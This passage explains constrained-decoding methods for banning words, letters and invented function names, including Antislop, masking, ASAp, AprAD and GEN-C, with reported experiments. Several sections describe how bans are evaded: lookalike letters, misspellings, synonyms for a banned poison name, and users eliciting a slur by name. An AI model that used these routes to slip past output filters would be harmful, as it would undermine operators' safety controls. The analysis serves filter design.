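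A soft ban is therefore weakest against the tokens a model is most likely to write. This is useful for style, because a word like "tapestry" is a cliché in a fantasy story but necessary in an essay about tapestries. If the model gives the word a high probability, that is a reasonable sign that the essay needs it.

Paech and colleagues tested this behaviour by asking for short stories that used a banned phrase exactly three times. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler allowed the phrases in these stories while still removing about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary writing. They regard this setting as the best balance for most uses.

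The same behaviour is a loophole when the ban is meant for safety, because a user who asks for a slur by name raises its probability, just as the test prompt did for the banned phrase. A soft ban would allow the slur in the text where someone had asked for it, while removing it from texts where the model had other good options. The sixth step of the method would also exempt the slur from further checks at that position.

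At a strength of 1, "Tapestry" drops out if any alternative has a probability above about one in a billion, so the formula leaves almost no loophole, though the software around it might. When the sampler reaches a server over an API, it works from a short list of likely tokens, and the configuration Paech and colleagues published for one of their training runs requests only 20 per position. That configuration also turns off an option that relaxes the sampling limits step by step until the software finds a permitted replacement. With the option off, some banned phrases will remain when the sampler finds no coherent alternative, according to the file's comments. An operator who needs a firm ban should turn the option on and end the response if the search still fails.

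### A test with up to 8,000 patterns

Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with token banning on Gemma-3-12b, using lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. For each combination of method and list, the model wrote 1,000 responses to creative writing prompts. Token banning applied a logit bias of −100, which, as described earlier, also blocks every other word that starts with a banned token.

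GPT-5 graded the writing on spelling, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. The unmodified model scored 67.8 out of 100, and the Antislop sampler scored slightly higher while removing every banned pattern. With token banning, the score fell to 28 at 8,000 patterns, and the text became repetitive, misspelled and incoherent.

The perfect suppression score is weak evidence of the method's quality, because the test counted the same patterns the sampler was built to delete. The quality scores are more informative, since removing so much text could have damaged the writing. A smaller test on 96 prompts from a different source gave similar results. But a single language model judged the writing, and Paech and colleagues say human raters should repeat the comparison. The slight improvement in quality could also come from removing clichés the judge dislikes, a benefit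 that would not carry over to a list of slurs or dangerous terms.

### The cost of frequent rollback

On one Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, the sampler cut the number of tokens generated per second by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same amount of text takes about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively.

Deleted text accounts for part of the slowdown. Paech and colleagues report that a long list can trigger hundreds of rollbacks in one response. If a story of 1,000 tokens needs 300 rollbacks, and each one deletes five tokens, the model has to generate 2,500 tokens to deliver 1,000. The tested version wasted more because it requested text from the server in chunks and checked for banned patterns only after each chunk was complete, so a match near the start of a chunk meant discarding the rest of it. Paech and colleagues describe their figures as a worst case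 and expect that building the sampler into the serving software would make it faster.

The Antislop lists consist of the phrases that the model overuses most. The number of rollbacks depends on how often the model writes something on the list, so a list of 8,000 slurs that it almost never writes should cause few. The software would still have to check the text against all 8,000 entries, but it would rarely have to regenerate any of it. Rollbacks would increase when users deliberately try to elicit banned words, so an operator should measure the slowdown on hostile prompts as well as normal ones.

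For applications where the slowdown is unacceptable, Paech and colleagues proposed training the model itself to avoid the banned phrases. Each rollback supplies a training example with the text so far, the token that began the banned phrase and several acceptable replacements. In one example, the text ends with "Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the replacements include "Nadia" and "Freya". The training method, Final Token Preference Optimization, raises the replacements' scores above the rejected token's while keeping all other tokens' scores close to their original values.

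On Gemma-3-12b, this training removed 92%, 90% and 83% of the banned patterns for lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns, and the writing scores stayed within 1% of the original or rose above it. The training damaged Llama-3.3-70B more easily, so Paech and colleagues trained less of the model and removed only 66% of the patterns on a list of 1,000.

A model trained to avoid the banned phrases needs no rollback and runs at normal speed, but it still produces some of them. This hardly matters for style, but where every violation matters, an operator could train the model first and still use the sampler to catch the remaining phrases. The sampler would then have fewer to remove.

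### String bans in serving software

Some programs for running models locally offer similar bans. According to Paech and colleagues, ExLlama can ban a list of strings outright with a mechanism like their own. The release notes for KoboldCpp 1.76 describe a feature that deletes a banned phrase when it appears and regenerates the passage. It accepts up to 48 phrases and ignores capitalization.

When phrase banning is on, KoboldCpp delays streamed text, and the delay grows with the length of the longest banned phrase. If that phrase has six tokens, the software must hold back the first five until it can check whether the sixth completes the match. One long entry therefore slows the display of every response, even if the model never writes that entry. Sentence patterns need an even larger buffer. One expression that Paech and colleagues used against "It's not X, it's Y" allows up to 100 characters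 in the first half alone.

A list written for one program can be harmful in another. Sukino, who publishes a list of clichés for role-play, warns that it works only in KoboldCpp, TabbyAPI and other software based on ExLlama. Sukino says other software can ban only individual tokens, so the list would break the model. This claim is too broad, since vLLM also accepts entries of several tokens, though it masks only the last token of each and doesn't roll back.

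### What a phrase ban misses

Even a hard ban applies only to the wording on the list. The Antislop software ignores capitalization but matches only whole words, so a ban on "cat" still allows "cats". Jon and colleagues noted in a 2023 machine translation benchmark that models can avoid banned words by slightly changing the spelling or using a closely related form. Regular expressions can cover many such variants, but someone has to anticipate them.

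Banning the phrases a model overuses may also lead it to overuse others. The pipeline that Paech and colleagues used to build their lists therefore runs at least twice. The second run generates new text under the first set of bans, checks for phrases that are now too common and can add them to the list.

This works for style because the replacements are usually acceptable. If the model can't call a princess Elara, any other name will do. But if it can't name a poison, it could give equally dangerous instructions using a synonym, a chemical formula or a description. Rollback even encourages this, since it returns the model to the point where it was about to name the poison and makes it choose the next best continuation.

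Paech and colleagues tested only creative writing and left suppressing toxic text to future work. They also warn that an automatically generated list could suppress legitimate dialects or minority styles, and recommend that a person review any list before use. The risk may be greater for a list of offensive terms, because the same word can be an insult, part of a quotation, or a group's own name for itself, and string matching doesn't distinguish between these uses.

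## Banning a letter or an invented function name: how far back to roll

When the Antislop sampler finds a banned phrase, it goes back to the first token of that phrase. With a banned letter, there is no obvious point to go back to. Suppose the letter E is forbidden, the model has written "At last, Tom finish", and the next token is "ed". Deleting "ed" leaves the verb ungrammatical. The software could go back further and replace "finish" or the whole sentence. Calls to functions that don't exist raise the same problem, because the choice that led to the invented name may be several tokens or several lines earlier.

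The rollback distance determines which permitted texts receive the probability of the deleted one. We judged each ban in the emoji example against the target distribution, and we need a general definition of that distribution for longer texts.

### The target distribution

Let P(w) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the complete text w, and let Z be the total probability of all texts that obey the rule. The target distribution Q is:

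Q(w) = P(w) / Z if w obeys the rule, and 0 if it doesn't

Every permitted text's probability is divided by the same Z, so the ratios between these probabilities stay the same. If the model was three times as likely to write one permitted story as another, it is still three times as likely to write it.

Melcer and colleagues use a model with only two tokens, A and B, to show how masking departs from the target distribution. The model writes two tokens, each equally likely to be A or B, so AA, AB, BA and BB each have a probability of 1/4. If the rule bans AA, the target distribution gives each of the other three strings a probability of 1/3.

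The mask doesn't affect the first token, because both A and B can begin a permitted string, so the model starts with A half the time. When it does, the mask blocks a second A, and the model has to write B. AB therefore ends up with a probability of 1/2, while BA and BB stay at 1/4. All of AA's probability has gone to AB, the only permitted string that also starts with A.

The distortion is much worse when the permitted ending is unlikely. Suppose B follows A with probability 0.0001. The unconstrained model would then write AB once in 20,000 attempts, and the target probability of AB would be about 0.0001. With a mask, the model still writes AB half the time, about 5,000 times too often, because it starts with A half the time and can then continue only with B.

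These errors multiply in a longer text. If a text contained five independent pairs like the ones in the first example, a mask would produce AB in all five with probability 1/32. The target probability is 1/243, so the mask makes this text about 7.6 times as likely as it should be.

### What a mask leaves out

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identifies the missing quantity. For any partial text x, let c(x) be the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from x, would finish with a text that obeys the rule. To sample from the target distribution one token at a time, the software would have to multiply the probability of each candidate token v by c(xv), where xv is x followed by v, and then rescale the results to sum to 1.

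In the second AA example, c is 0.0001 after an opening A and 1 after an opening B. Multiplying the two opening probabilities of 0.5 by these values and rescaling gives A a probability of about 0.0001, which matches the target. A mask uses 1 in place of c whenever c is above zero, so it treats a token that almost always leads to a violation the same as one that never does.

Computing c exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is infeasible for a real model. But ignoring c can undo the effect of a prompt. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1. Without a constraint, it did this about 90% of the time. They then added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1. Eight of the 17 permitted strings end in 1, so the model could still follow the prompt. With the mask,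 only 30% of its outputs ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and after a first 0 the grammar forced it to write 00000.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling produces the target distribution exactly. The software lets the model generate a whole output without constraint, discards it if it breaks the rule, and starts again. This doesn't favour any permitted text over another, so their relative probabilities don't change.

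The drawback is the cost. On average the software needs 1/Z attempts. If each token has a probability p of causing a violation, a text of d tokens is clean with probability (1 − p)^d, and the expected number of attempts is:

1 / (1 − p)^d

With p at 0.02 and d at 200, the expected number of attempts is about 57. Stopping each attempt at its first violation makes failed attempts shorter, but the model still generates about 2,800 tokens on average to produce a 200-token text. The number of attempts grows exponentially with length, so a text of 100 tokens would need about 7.5 attempts on average and one of 400 tokens would need more than 3,000.

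A ban on a common vowel is far harder to satisfy. If one token in five contained the letter, generating 200 tokens without it would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ attempts. Melcer and colleagues call a set of violations "dense" when the probability of hitting one approaches 1 as the text gets longer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) says constrained decoding was developed because rejection sampling is inefficient.

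### ASAp: removing each failed text

Rejection sampling can produce the same failed text many times. Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures, or ASAp, uses each failure to correct the probabilities for the next attempt. Park and colleagues introduced the method, and Melcer and colleagues describe a version that works by rollback:

1. Start with a working distribution equal to the model's own.
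2. Draw a text from the working distribution.
3. If the text obeys the rule, return it.
4. If it doesn't, remove that text from the working distribution and go back to step 2, unless the computing budget has run out.

In step 4, the software has to remove one text without changing the ratios between the others. It works from the last token of the failed text to the first. At each token, it calculates the probability that the model, from that point, writes that token and the rest of the failed text. It subtracts this from the token's probability and rescales the probabilities of all the options so they add up to 1.

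In the first AA example, the software starts with the second A, which had a probability of 1/2 after the first. The rest of the failed text from there is just that A, so the software subtracts 1/2, leaving 0. B is now certain to follow an opening A. From the first A, the rest of the failed text is AA, with a probability of 1/4. The software then subtracts 1/4 from the first A's probability of 1/2. This leaves 1/4 for A and 1/2 for B, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The next attempt therefore produces AB with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, and BA and BB with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 each, matching the target probabilities.

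The software can accept the first permitted text it draws, even if it has found only a few of the possible violations. Removing failed texts never changes the relative probabilities of the permitted ones, so the accepted text follows the target distribution whichever attempt produces it.

ASAp saves the most attempts when a few texts account for most of the violations. If a single banned text has a probability of 0.9 and everything else is allowed, rejection sampling takes 10 attempts on average and ASAp never takes more than two. But a model that isn't allowed to use the letter E has a huge number of ways to fail, and removing one of them barely improves the next attempt's chance of success. With dense sets of banned texts like this one, ASAp is about as slow as rejection sampling.

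The original version by Park and colleagues instead applies a grammar mask to every draw, so all of its outputs are valid, but the first one has the same distortion as ordinary masking. After each output, the software adds up the probability that the mask removed and uses the total to lower its estimates of c. If the first output in the binary example is 00000, the estimate of c after an opening 0 falls from 1 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the next output will almost certainly start with 1. The outputs approach the target distribution only after many samples from the same prompt.

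Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B for each of 36 programming and parsing problems. On some problems, the distribution had barely moved toward the target after all 2,000. Getting closer to the target also didn't always improve the answers. On one string-manipulation problem, ASAp wrote a correct program 1,588 times and masking did so 12 times. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, ASAp was correct 69 times and masking 363 times, because the distortion from masking happened to favour the most likely output. A chatbot that writes one answer per request would gain nothing from this version, since its first sample is no better than a masked one.

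The bookkeeping can also take a lot of time and memory. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) reports that ASAp needed about 84 minutes per sample under a full grammar for SQL, the standard database query language, and that its memory use grew by 7 to 8 MiB with every token. The paper's own method, SHIM, took 3 to 4 seconds per sample and less than 2 MiB. It trains a small model once, in advance, to correct the mask's probabilities. SHIM suits a fixed grammar, but a rule that changes with each user would need a new corrector.

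### AprAD: testing how much of the text to keep

ASAp throws away the whole text even when only its last word was wrong. Approximately Aligned Decoding (AprAD), which Melcer and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, keeps as much of the failed text as it can. It uses a test from speculative decoding, a common way to speed up large models, to determine how much to keep.

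In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model computes probabilities for all of them at once. The software goes through the draft in order. If the large model gives a token at least as much probability as the small one did, the software keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first token it rejects, it discards that token and the rest of the draft, then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does, in proportion to the difference. The final text has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had generated it alone.

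AprAD uses only one model, but each violation gives it two distributions, one from before the software removes the failed text and one from after. The old distribution takes the place of the small model, the new one takes the place of the large model, and the failed text is the draft. The full procedure is:

1. Start with a working distribution equal to the model's own.
2. Draw one token and add it to the text.
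3. If the text still obeys the rule, go back to step 2, or stop if the text is finished.
4. If it breaks the rule, calculate a new distribution with the failed text removed, as in ASAp.
5. Go through the failed text from the first generated token. Keep each token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one, or always if the new one is at least as high.
6. At the first token that fails this test, delete it and everything after it, and draw a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen.
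7. Make the new distribution the working one and go back to step 2.

Steps 4 to 6 don't call the model again, because the software has already stored the probabilities. The last token of the failed text now has a probability of 0, so the software always deletes at least that token.

For any earlier token, let t be its probability before the failure and r the probability that the rest of the failed text would follow it. Substituting these into the subtraction from ASAp gives the chance of keeping the token:

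(1 − r) / (1 − t × r)

If a token had a probability of 0.3 and the rest of the failed text then had a 90% chance of following, the software keeps the token only 14% of the time. If the token's probability was 0.99 instead, the chance of keeping it rises to 92%, because there was little else to write at that position. And if the rest of the failed text had only a 0.1% chance of following, the software almost always keeps the token, since it did little to cause the violation. Rollback therefore tends to end at a recent point where the model had real alternatives and the token it chose was likely to lead to a violation.

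In the first AA example, the opening A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the software keeps it two thirds of the time and then has to write B. One third of the time, it replaces the opening A with B and draws a new second token. Combined with the first attempts that were already clean, this gives:

| String | Unconstrained | Target and ASAp | Masking | AprAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
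| AB | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| BA | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.292 |
| BB | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.292 |

AprAD halves the error here, and reduces it far more when the permitted ending is rare. If B follows A with a probability of 0.0001, AprAD produces AB with a probability of 0.00015, which is 1.5 times the target, while masking produces it at 5,000 times the target. For a single banned string of two tokens, the ratio to the target is 1 + r(1 − t) under AprAD, which is always below 2, but has no upper limit under masking. In the emoji example, the siblings have a target probability of 0.091. AprAD would give them 0.132, and masking the final token gives them 0.5.

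Some distortion remains because the software runs the test only after a violation. In the AA example, a quarter of first attempts produce AB and pass unchecked. To match the target, the software would have to check some of those opening As too. But identifying them requires exploring what else might have followed, which the method is designed to avoid.

### Masking as a rollback of one token

Melcer and colleagues point out that masking, ASAp and AprAD are versions of the same loop. In each case, the software draws a token, checks the text and, after a violation, removes the failed text from the distribution. Only the next instruction differs:

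- **Masking** deletes the last token and keeps everything before it.
- **ASAp** deletes everything back to the start.
- **AprAD** runs the acceptance test and deletes a variable amount.

Masking fits this scheme because, as in the three-token example at the start, drawing a forbidden token and deleting it leads to the same output as blocking it in advance. But a mask has to cover the whole vocabulary at every step, while a detector only has to check the token the model drew. Rollback can therefore enforce rules that are too slow to test against a hundred thousand candidates, even if it only goes back one token.

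The scheme also allows intermediate rollback distances. Melcer and colleagues suggest adding a setting to the acceptance test. A stricter test would move AprAD toward ASAp, and a more lenient one would move it toward masking.

They measured the trade-off in a simulation where the target distribution was known exactly. The simulated model wrote three tokens, choosing A, B or C with equal probability each time, and each method generated 10,000 strings under various bans. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is 0 when they are identical. The figures in brackets are model calls per output token.

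| Banned strings | Masking | AprAD | ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0014 (1.00) | 0.0014 (1.00) | 0.0014 (1.00) |
| AAA | 0.0075 (1.00) | 0.0046 (1.00) | 0.0014 (1.02) |
| AAA and AAC | 0.0429 (1.00) | 0.0157 (1.01) | 0.0012 (1.04) |
| All that start with A, except AAC | 0.3836 (1.11) | 0.1540 (1.21) | 0.0014 (1.23) |
| All except AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | 0.1771 (1.67) | 0.0521 (2.14) | 0.0000 (3.64) |

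The first row shows how much divergence to expect from random variation in 10,000 samples, and ASAp's divergence never exceeds that amount. In the fourth row, masking starts with A a third of the time and is then forced to produce AAC, which should appear only once in 19 strings. AprAD removes more than half of the divergence in that row, but ASAp removes nearly all of it with almost the same amount of computation. ASAp can find the violations quickly because there are only 27 possible strings. The case for AprAD depends on longer texts, where ASAp can't find them quickly.

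### Writing without a vowel

To test this, Melcer and colleagues used the letter ban described at the start. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct five tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie, and banned each of the five vowels in turn. Each of the 25 resulting prompts also told the model to avoid the banned letter. Each of the four methods produced one text per prompt.

Four AI researchers not otherwise involved in the experiment each rated 25 texts, in random order and without being told which method had produced them. They scored quality from 1 to 5 and, from 1 to 3, how well the text followed the intent of the ban, which was to avoid the letter by choosing suitable words. Any text that contained the letter automatically received a 1 for intent.

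| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent (1–3) | Model calls per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.20 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

With only the instruction in the prompt and no ban, every text received the lowest score for intent. But a similar instruction worked on most cards in the Taboo test. A model that handles text as tokens has no direct access to the letters inside them, which probably makes a banned letter much harder to avoid than a banned word.

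ASAp's low quality score is a poor measure of its writing, because ASAp often returned only a fragment, such as "To create" or "The". It was limited to 2,000 model calls, ten times the maximum length of a text, and used most of them on failed attempts. Several raters also treated the fragments as violating the intent of the ban. With an unlimited budget, ASAp would produce the target distribution, but judging by the earlier calculation, it might never finish if the banned letter were a common vowel.

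AprAD scored 0.16 below the unconstrained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 25 texts per method. It scored 0.96 above masking, which is about 2.3 times the standard error if the published spreads are standard deviations. That lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain. Only one person rated each text, and raters could easily recognize masked texts even without a label. Melcer and colleagues had also highlighted the lookalike letters for the raters.

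### How masked text evaded the ban

None of the masked texts contained the banned letter, but many avoided it in ways that defeated the point of the exercise:

- **Misspelling:** without I, the model measured a tie in "unches". Without O, the wide end of the tie was "anchered" on the left.
- **Dropped letters:** a story without E began in readable English and soon turned into strings of consonants such as "hd lvd".
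- **Accents:** a review of the *Mona Lisa* without A placed the painting in "Fránce".
- **Other alphabets:** a history of artificial intelligence without U gave Alan Turing's surname in Russian.

By the time the mask blocked the letter, the model had already begun a word or phrase that needed it, and the next most likely option was often the same word spelled another way. Each misspelling became part of the text the model was continuing. This may explain why the story got worse as it went on, since a language model tends to continue in the style of what it has already written.

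AprAD used the same detector and would have accepted all of these spellings, but it produced fewer of them because it could return to a point before the problem word and write a different one. Garbled text is rare in the target distribution for the same reason it is rare in the model's ordinary writing, so a method that stays closer to the target evades the same rule less often.

It still happened sometimes. In its own *Mona Lisa* review without the letter A, AprAD called the painter "Leonymus Léonifor de Vinci". Other texts read smoothly but made little sense. One described elephants as having prehensile ears, and some of the instructions for tying a tie would not produce a knot. Raters were asked to judge general quality, with no mention of accuracy, so their scores may not fully reflect such mistakes.

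These evasions matter for a safety filter because a slur with one letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike is just as readable to a person, but a string match will miss it. Software can convert accented letters and lookalikes to their plain forms before checking, which catches two of the four evasions. Misspellings and dropped letters are harder to catch without also blocking legitimate names and foreign words. Rolling back further makes evasion less likely without requiring anyone to list every variant. It doesn't help when the user has asked for the evasion, because the altered spelling is then among the model's most likely outputs.

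### Avoiding function names that don't exist

The second experiment concerned a much rarer kind of violation, in which a code model calls a function or uses a variable that doesn't exist. Melcer and colleagues built a detector from Pyright, a tool that checks Python code for errors, and tested the same methods on BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks. Two sizes of StarCoder2, an open code model, each wrote five programs per task.

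Later code can repair an undefined name, just as it can close an open bracket. For instance, the model could follow `example(foo.bar` with `for foo in items)`, which defines `foo` after its first use. The detector therefore let doubtful cases pass.

All methods used the same random seed, so their programs were identical until the detector found something. The table covers only the tasks where at least one program differed, 233 for the larger model and 304 for the smaller one. A name error is a crash that Python reports when a program uses an undefined name.

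| Model and method | Passed all tests | Free of name errors | Model calls per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15B, unconstrained | 21.4% | 83.1% | 1.00 |
| 15B, masking | 22.1% | 93.0% | 1.01 |
| 15B, AprAD | 25.9% | 97.6% | 1.08 |
| 15B, ASAp | 26.1% | 97.6% | 1.56 |
| 7B, unconstrained | 11.9% | 80.0% | 1.00 |
| 7B, masking | 12.4% | 89.1% | 1.01 |
| 7B, AprAD | 14.5% | 95.0% | 1.06 |
| 7B, ASAp | 15.2% | 95.2% | 1.47 |

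Masking removed more than half of the name errors for the larger model but hardly increased the number of working programs. An example suggests why. Suppose a model is writing code to average a list and produces `math.average`, which doesn't exist in Python. A mask can block `average`, but the model still has to choose another function from the `math` module, and none of them computes an average. Rollback can return to the point before `math`, so the model can write `statistics.mean` instead.

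Programs generated with masking also had more name errors than those generated with AprAD, even though both methods used the same detector. A model forced to continue from a bad start may make more name errors that the cautious detector misses. The count leaves out some invented names for every method, because a program can crash for another reason before it reaches them.

These differences shrink when the results include the tasks where no method changed anything. Over the whole benchmark, the larger model passed 30.6% of the time without a constraint, 30.8% with masking and 31.6% with either AprAD or ASAp. Only 5% of its unconstrained programs ended in a name error, so there was little to correct. For the same reason, ASAp needed only 1.11 calls per token over the whole benchmark, compared with 321 in the letter test. When violations are this rare, starting again adds little computation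 on average, although the amount for a single program can vary widely.

The models in both experiments are small and date from 2023 and 2024. A stronger model would probably invent fewer function names, which would reduce the benefit further. It might also follow the instruction to avoid a letter more reliably, so a mask would distort the text less often. The arithmetic of the AA example would still hold, because a mask distorts the output of any model that is about to break the rule.

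### Variable rollback and streaming

AprAD is harder to combine with streaming than a phrase ban, which needs a buffer only as long as its longest banned phrase. AprAD's acceptance test starts at the first generated token, so a single violation could in principle delete the whole response. To guarantee that the user never sees text that it later withdraws, the software would have to buffer the whole response.

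An operator could limit the test to tokens still in the buffer and treat those already sent as fixed. The rule would be enforced just as strictly, as long as some permitted continuation remained, but more of the distortion would return. With a one-token buffer, the software could delete only the token that caused the violation, which is equivalent to masking. A longer buffer would let it undo more of the earlier choices. Because the test usually keeps most of the text, a buffer of a sentence or two might preserve much of the benefit, but the published scores come from rollback without this limit.

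AprAD's speed also varied widely between prompts. In the letter test, it averaged 4.20 model calls per token, with a spread of 4.53. A user would see the text stream at normal speed, then pause while the software looks for another way to finish the sentence.

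## Banning toxic expressions without distorting other text

Rolling back further, as AprAD does, reduces the distortion that a ban causes. Importance sampling can also correct the distortion, without deleting any text. The software generates several drafts under the ban, calculates how much the ban shifted each draft's probability, and uses the results to choose which one to deliver. This method suits a list of toxic expressions, where the operator wants to remove the listed words and leave other text unchanged.

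### Weighting several drafts

Let R(w) be the probability that an easy method, such as a mask, produces the text w, and let P(w) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes it. The importance weight of a draft is:

weight(w) = P(w) / R(w) if w obeys the rule, and 0 if it doesn't

The software picks one draft at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Researchers also call this step resampling, although it selects among existing texts. Texts get low weights if the mask produces them too often and high weights if it produces them too rarely. The target distribution divides every P(w) by the same constant, so the software doesn't need to compute it.

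With a mask, the weight is easy to calculate. At each step, the mask divides the probabilities of the permitted tokens by their sum. The weight is the product of these sums over the whole text.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two tokens, `a` and `b`. The model starts with `a` 90% of the time. It writes `a` next 1% of the time after `a`, but 99% of the time after `b`. The rule allows only `aa` and `ba`.

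| Text | Unconstrained | Masked | Weight | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| ba | 0.099 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.917 |

The mask reverses the model's preference, for the same reason as in the earlier AA example. Suppose the software makes ten masked drafts and gets nine copies of aa and one of ba. The nine copies of aa have a total weight of 0.09 and the one copy of ba has a weight of 0.99, so the software picks ba with probability 0.99 / 1.08 ≈ 0.917, which matches the target.

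But ten drafts will contain no ba about 35% of the time, and weighting can't select a text that wasn't drafted. Averaged over every possible set of drafts, the software outputs ba 10% of the time with one draft, 61% with ten and 89% with fifty. All of these drafts obey the rule, so using fewer makes the probabilities less accurate but never lets a violation through.

### Building a draft around an unconstrained sample

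The fewer drafts the software can afford, the more it matters that the easy distribution is already close to the target. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, replace the mask with a distribution built around something the model has already written. Their method, GEN-C, works as follows:

1. The model writes a sample s with no constraint.
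2. For each position in s, the software calculates how likely each vocabulary token would be there if all the other tokens, before and after it, stayed the same.
3. It treats the positions as independent. This gives a local distribution, in which texts close to s are the most likely.
4. It removes every text that breaks the rule from the local distribution and rescales the rest.
5. It draws a replacement y from what remains and calculates its weight.
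6. After several rounds, it selects one of the replacements by weight.

Step 4 takes only multiplication and addition because the positions are independent. It would be infeasible with the model's own distribution, where each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. Suppose a banned expression has two tokens and can occur at only one place in the text, where its tokens have local probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The software removes exactly 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the probability and divides the rest by 0.8. For longer lists of banned expressions, it arranges these calculations in a circuit that reuses intermediate results.

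In one of the paper's examples, the model writes "He's full of" followed by a swear word, and the method returns "He's full time employed", whereas a mask could have changed only the swear word.

If L_s is the local distribution around s, the weight of a permitted y is:

weight = P(y) × L_y(s) / (P(s) × L_s(y | rule))

The denominator is the probability that the model wrote s and the software then drew y from the permitted texts around it. The numerator contains P(y), which favours replacements that the model would be likely to write. The factor L_y(s) accounts for the many different samples that could have led to the same y. It sums to 1 over those samples, so it doesn't change the target.

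The weight also covers alternative tokenizations, such as the 16 ways to write "talk" in Gemma 2's tokens. The software first converts y to its standard tokens, then assigns a weight of 0 if they contain a banned expression.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model would have to evaluate two million variants of each sample. In the toxicity experiment, Ahmed and colleagues considered only the most likely tokens because they lacked the computing resources for the full calculation.

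### The detoxification test

The rule in this experiment banned every entry on a public list of profanity and slurs, with and without a leading space. These entries contained 871 different tokens, some of them harmless on their own. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, generated completions of at most 20 tokens for 10,000 prompts chosen at random from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of nearly 100,000 sentence openings that range from harmless to very toxic.

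Ahmed and colleagues compared GEN-C with the unconstrained model and with a mask that blocked a listed expression at the point where the model would have completed it. Perspective API, an automated service, rated the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. The table shows the highest rating among five completions of the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one completion was toxic. (The paper's text gives the number of completions as 25, but its results table says five.)

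| | Unconstrained | Masking | GEN-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating, toxic prompts | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Highest rating, nontoxic prompts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Any toxic completion, toxic prompts | 38.30% | 32.43% | 28.00% |
| Any toxic completion, nontoxic prompts | 7.60% | 6.93% | 6.35% |
| Perplexity | 14.45 | 14.50 | 14.50 |

GEN-C reduced the share of toxic prompts that led to a toxic completion by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the mask. Both methods exclude the same words, so the difference must come from the surrounding text. After "He's full of", a mask can block the swear word, but the model will probably finish the insult some other way. GEN-C can also replace "of", and its weights penalize drafts the model would have been unlikely to write.

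Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, in this case the larger Llama3-70B, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. Neither ban noticeably changed perplexity, which is good evidence that the bans didn't garble the text as masking did in the stories without E. It is weaker evidence that permitted completions kept their original probabilities, since fluent text can still be text that the unconstrained model would rarely generate.

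The toxicity experiment shows an advantage over masking but doesn't compare GEN-C with rejection sampling, which discards completions that contain a listed word and tries again. Rejection sampling reproduces the target distribution exactly and would probably take little compute here. If all toxic prompts carried the same risk, a 38.3% chance of at least one toxic completion in five would mean that only about 9% of individual completions were toxic. Most 20-token completions would then pass on the first attempt, unless listed words often appear in text that Perspective doesn't rate as toxic. Ahmed and colleagues did test repeated sampling on a path-finding task, where it found a shortest path on 69.10% of maps, compared with 78.13% for GEN-C.

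### Weighting drafts while the model writes them

If the software weights only finished drafts, it wastes computation on those that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo applies the same idea during generation. The software writes several texts in parallel, called particles, and repeats three steps, as Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe them:

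1. It adds one token to each particle, drawn from an easy distribution such as the masked model.
2. It updates each particle's weight.
3. It draws a new set of particles from the current ones, in proportion to their weights. Promising texts can appear several times in the new set, and unpromising ones tend to disappear.

With a mask, the weight in step 2 is the total probability of the permitted tokens at that position. Lipkin and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A particle that reads "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" still satisfies the rule, but nearly all the probability is on finishing "mortgage". The total probability of the permitted tokens is therefore close to zero, and the particle will probably be replaced by a copy of one that doesn't contain the start of that word.

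This has much the same effect as rollback, but the alternative text already exists when it is needed. Streaming is still a problem because the software can safely send only the opening that all surviving particles share.

### Testing only the tokens that the model draws

A mask supplies the weight for each step, but only by checking the whole vocabulary, which is too slow for some rules. The method of Lipkin and colleagues, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, checks far fewer tokens:

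1. Draw a token from the model's probabilities and check it.
2. If it breaks the rule, remove it, rescale the remaining probabilities and draw again, until a token passes. This is the token the software will use.
3. Keep drawing in the same way, without restoring the rejected tokens, until a second token passes. The software discards this one and uses only the number of rejections.
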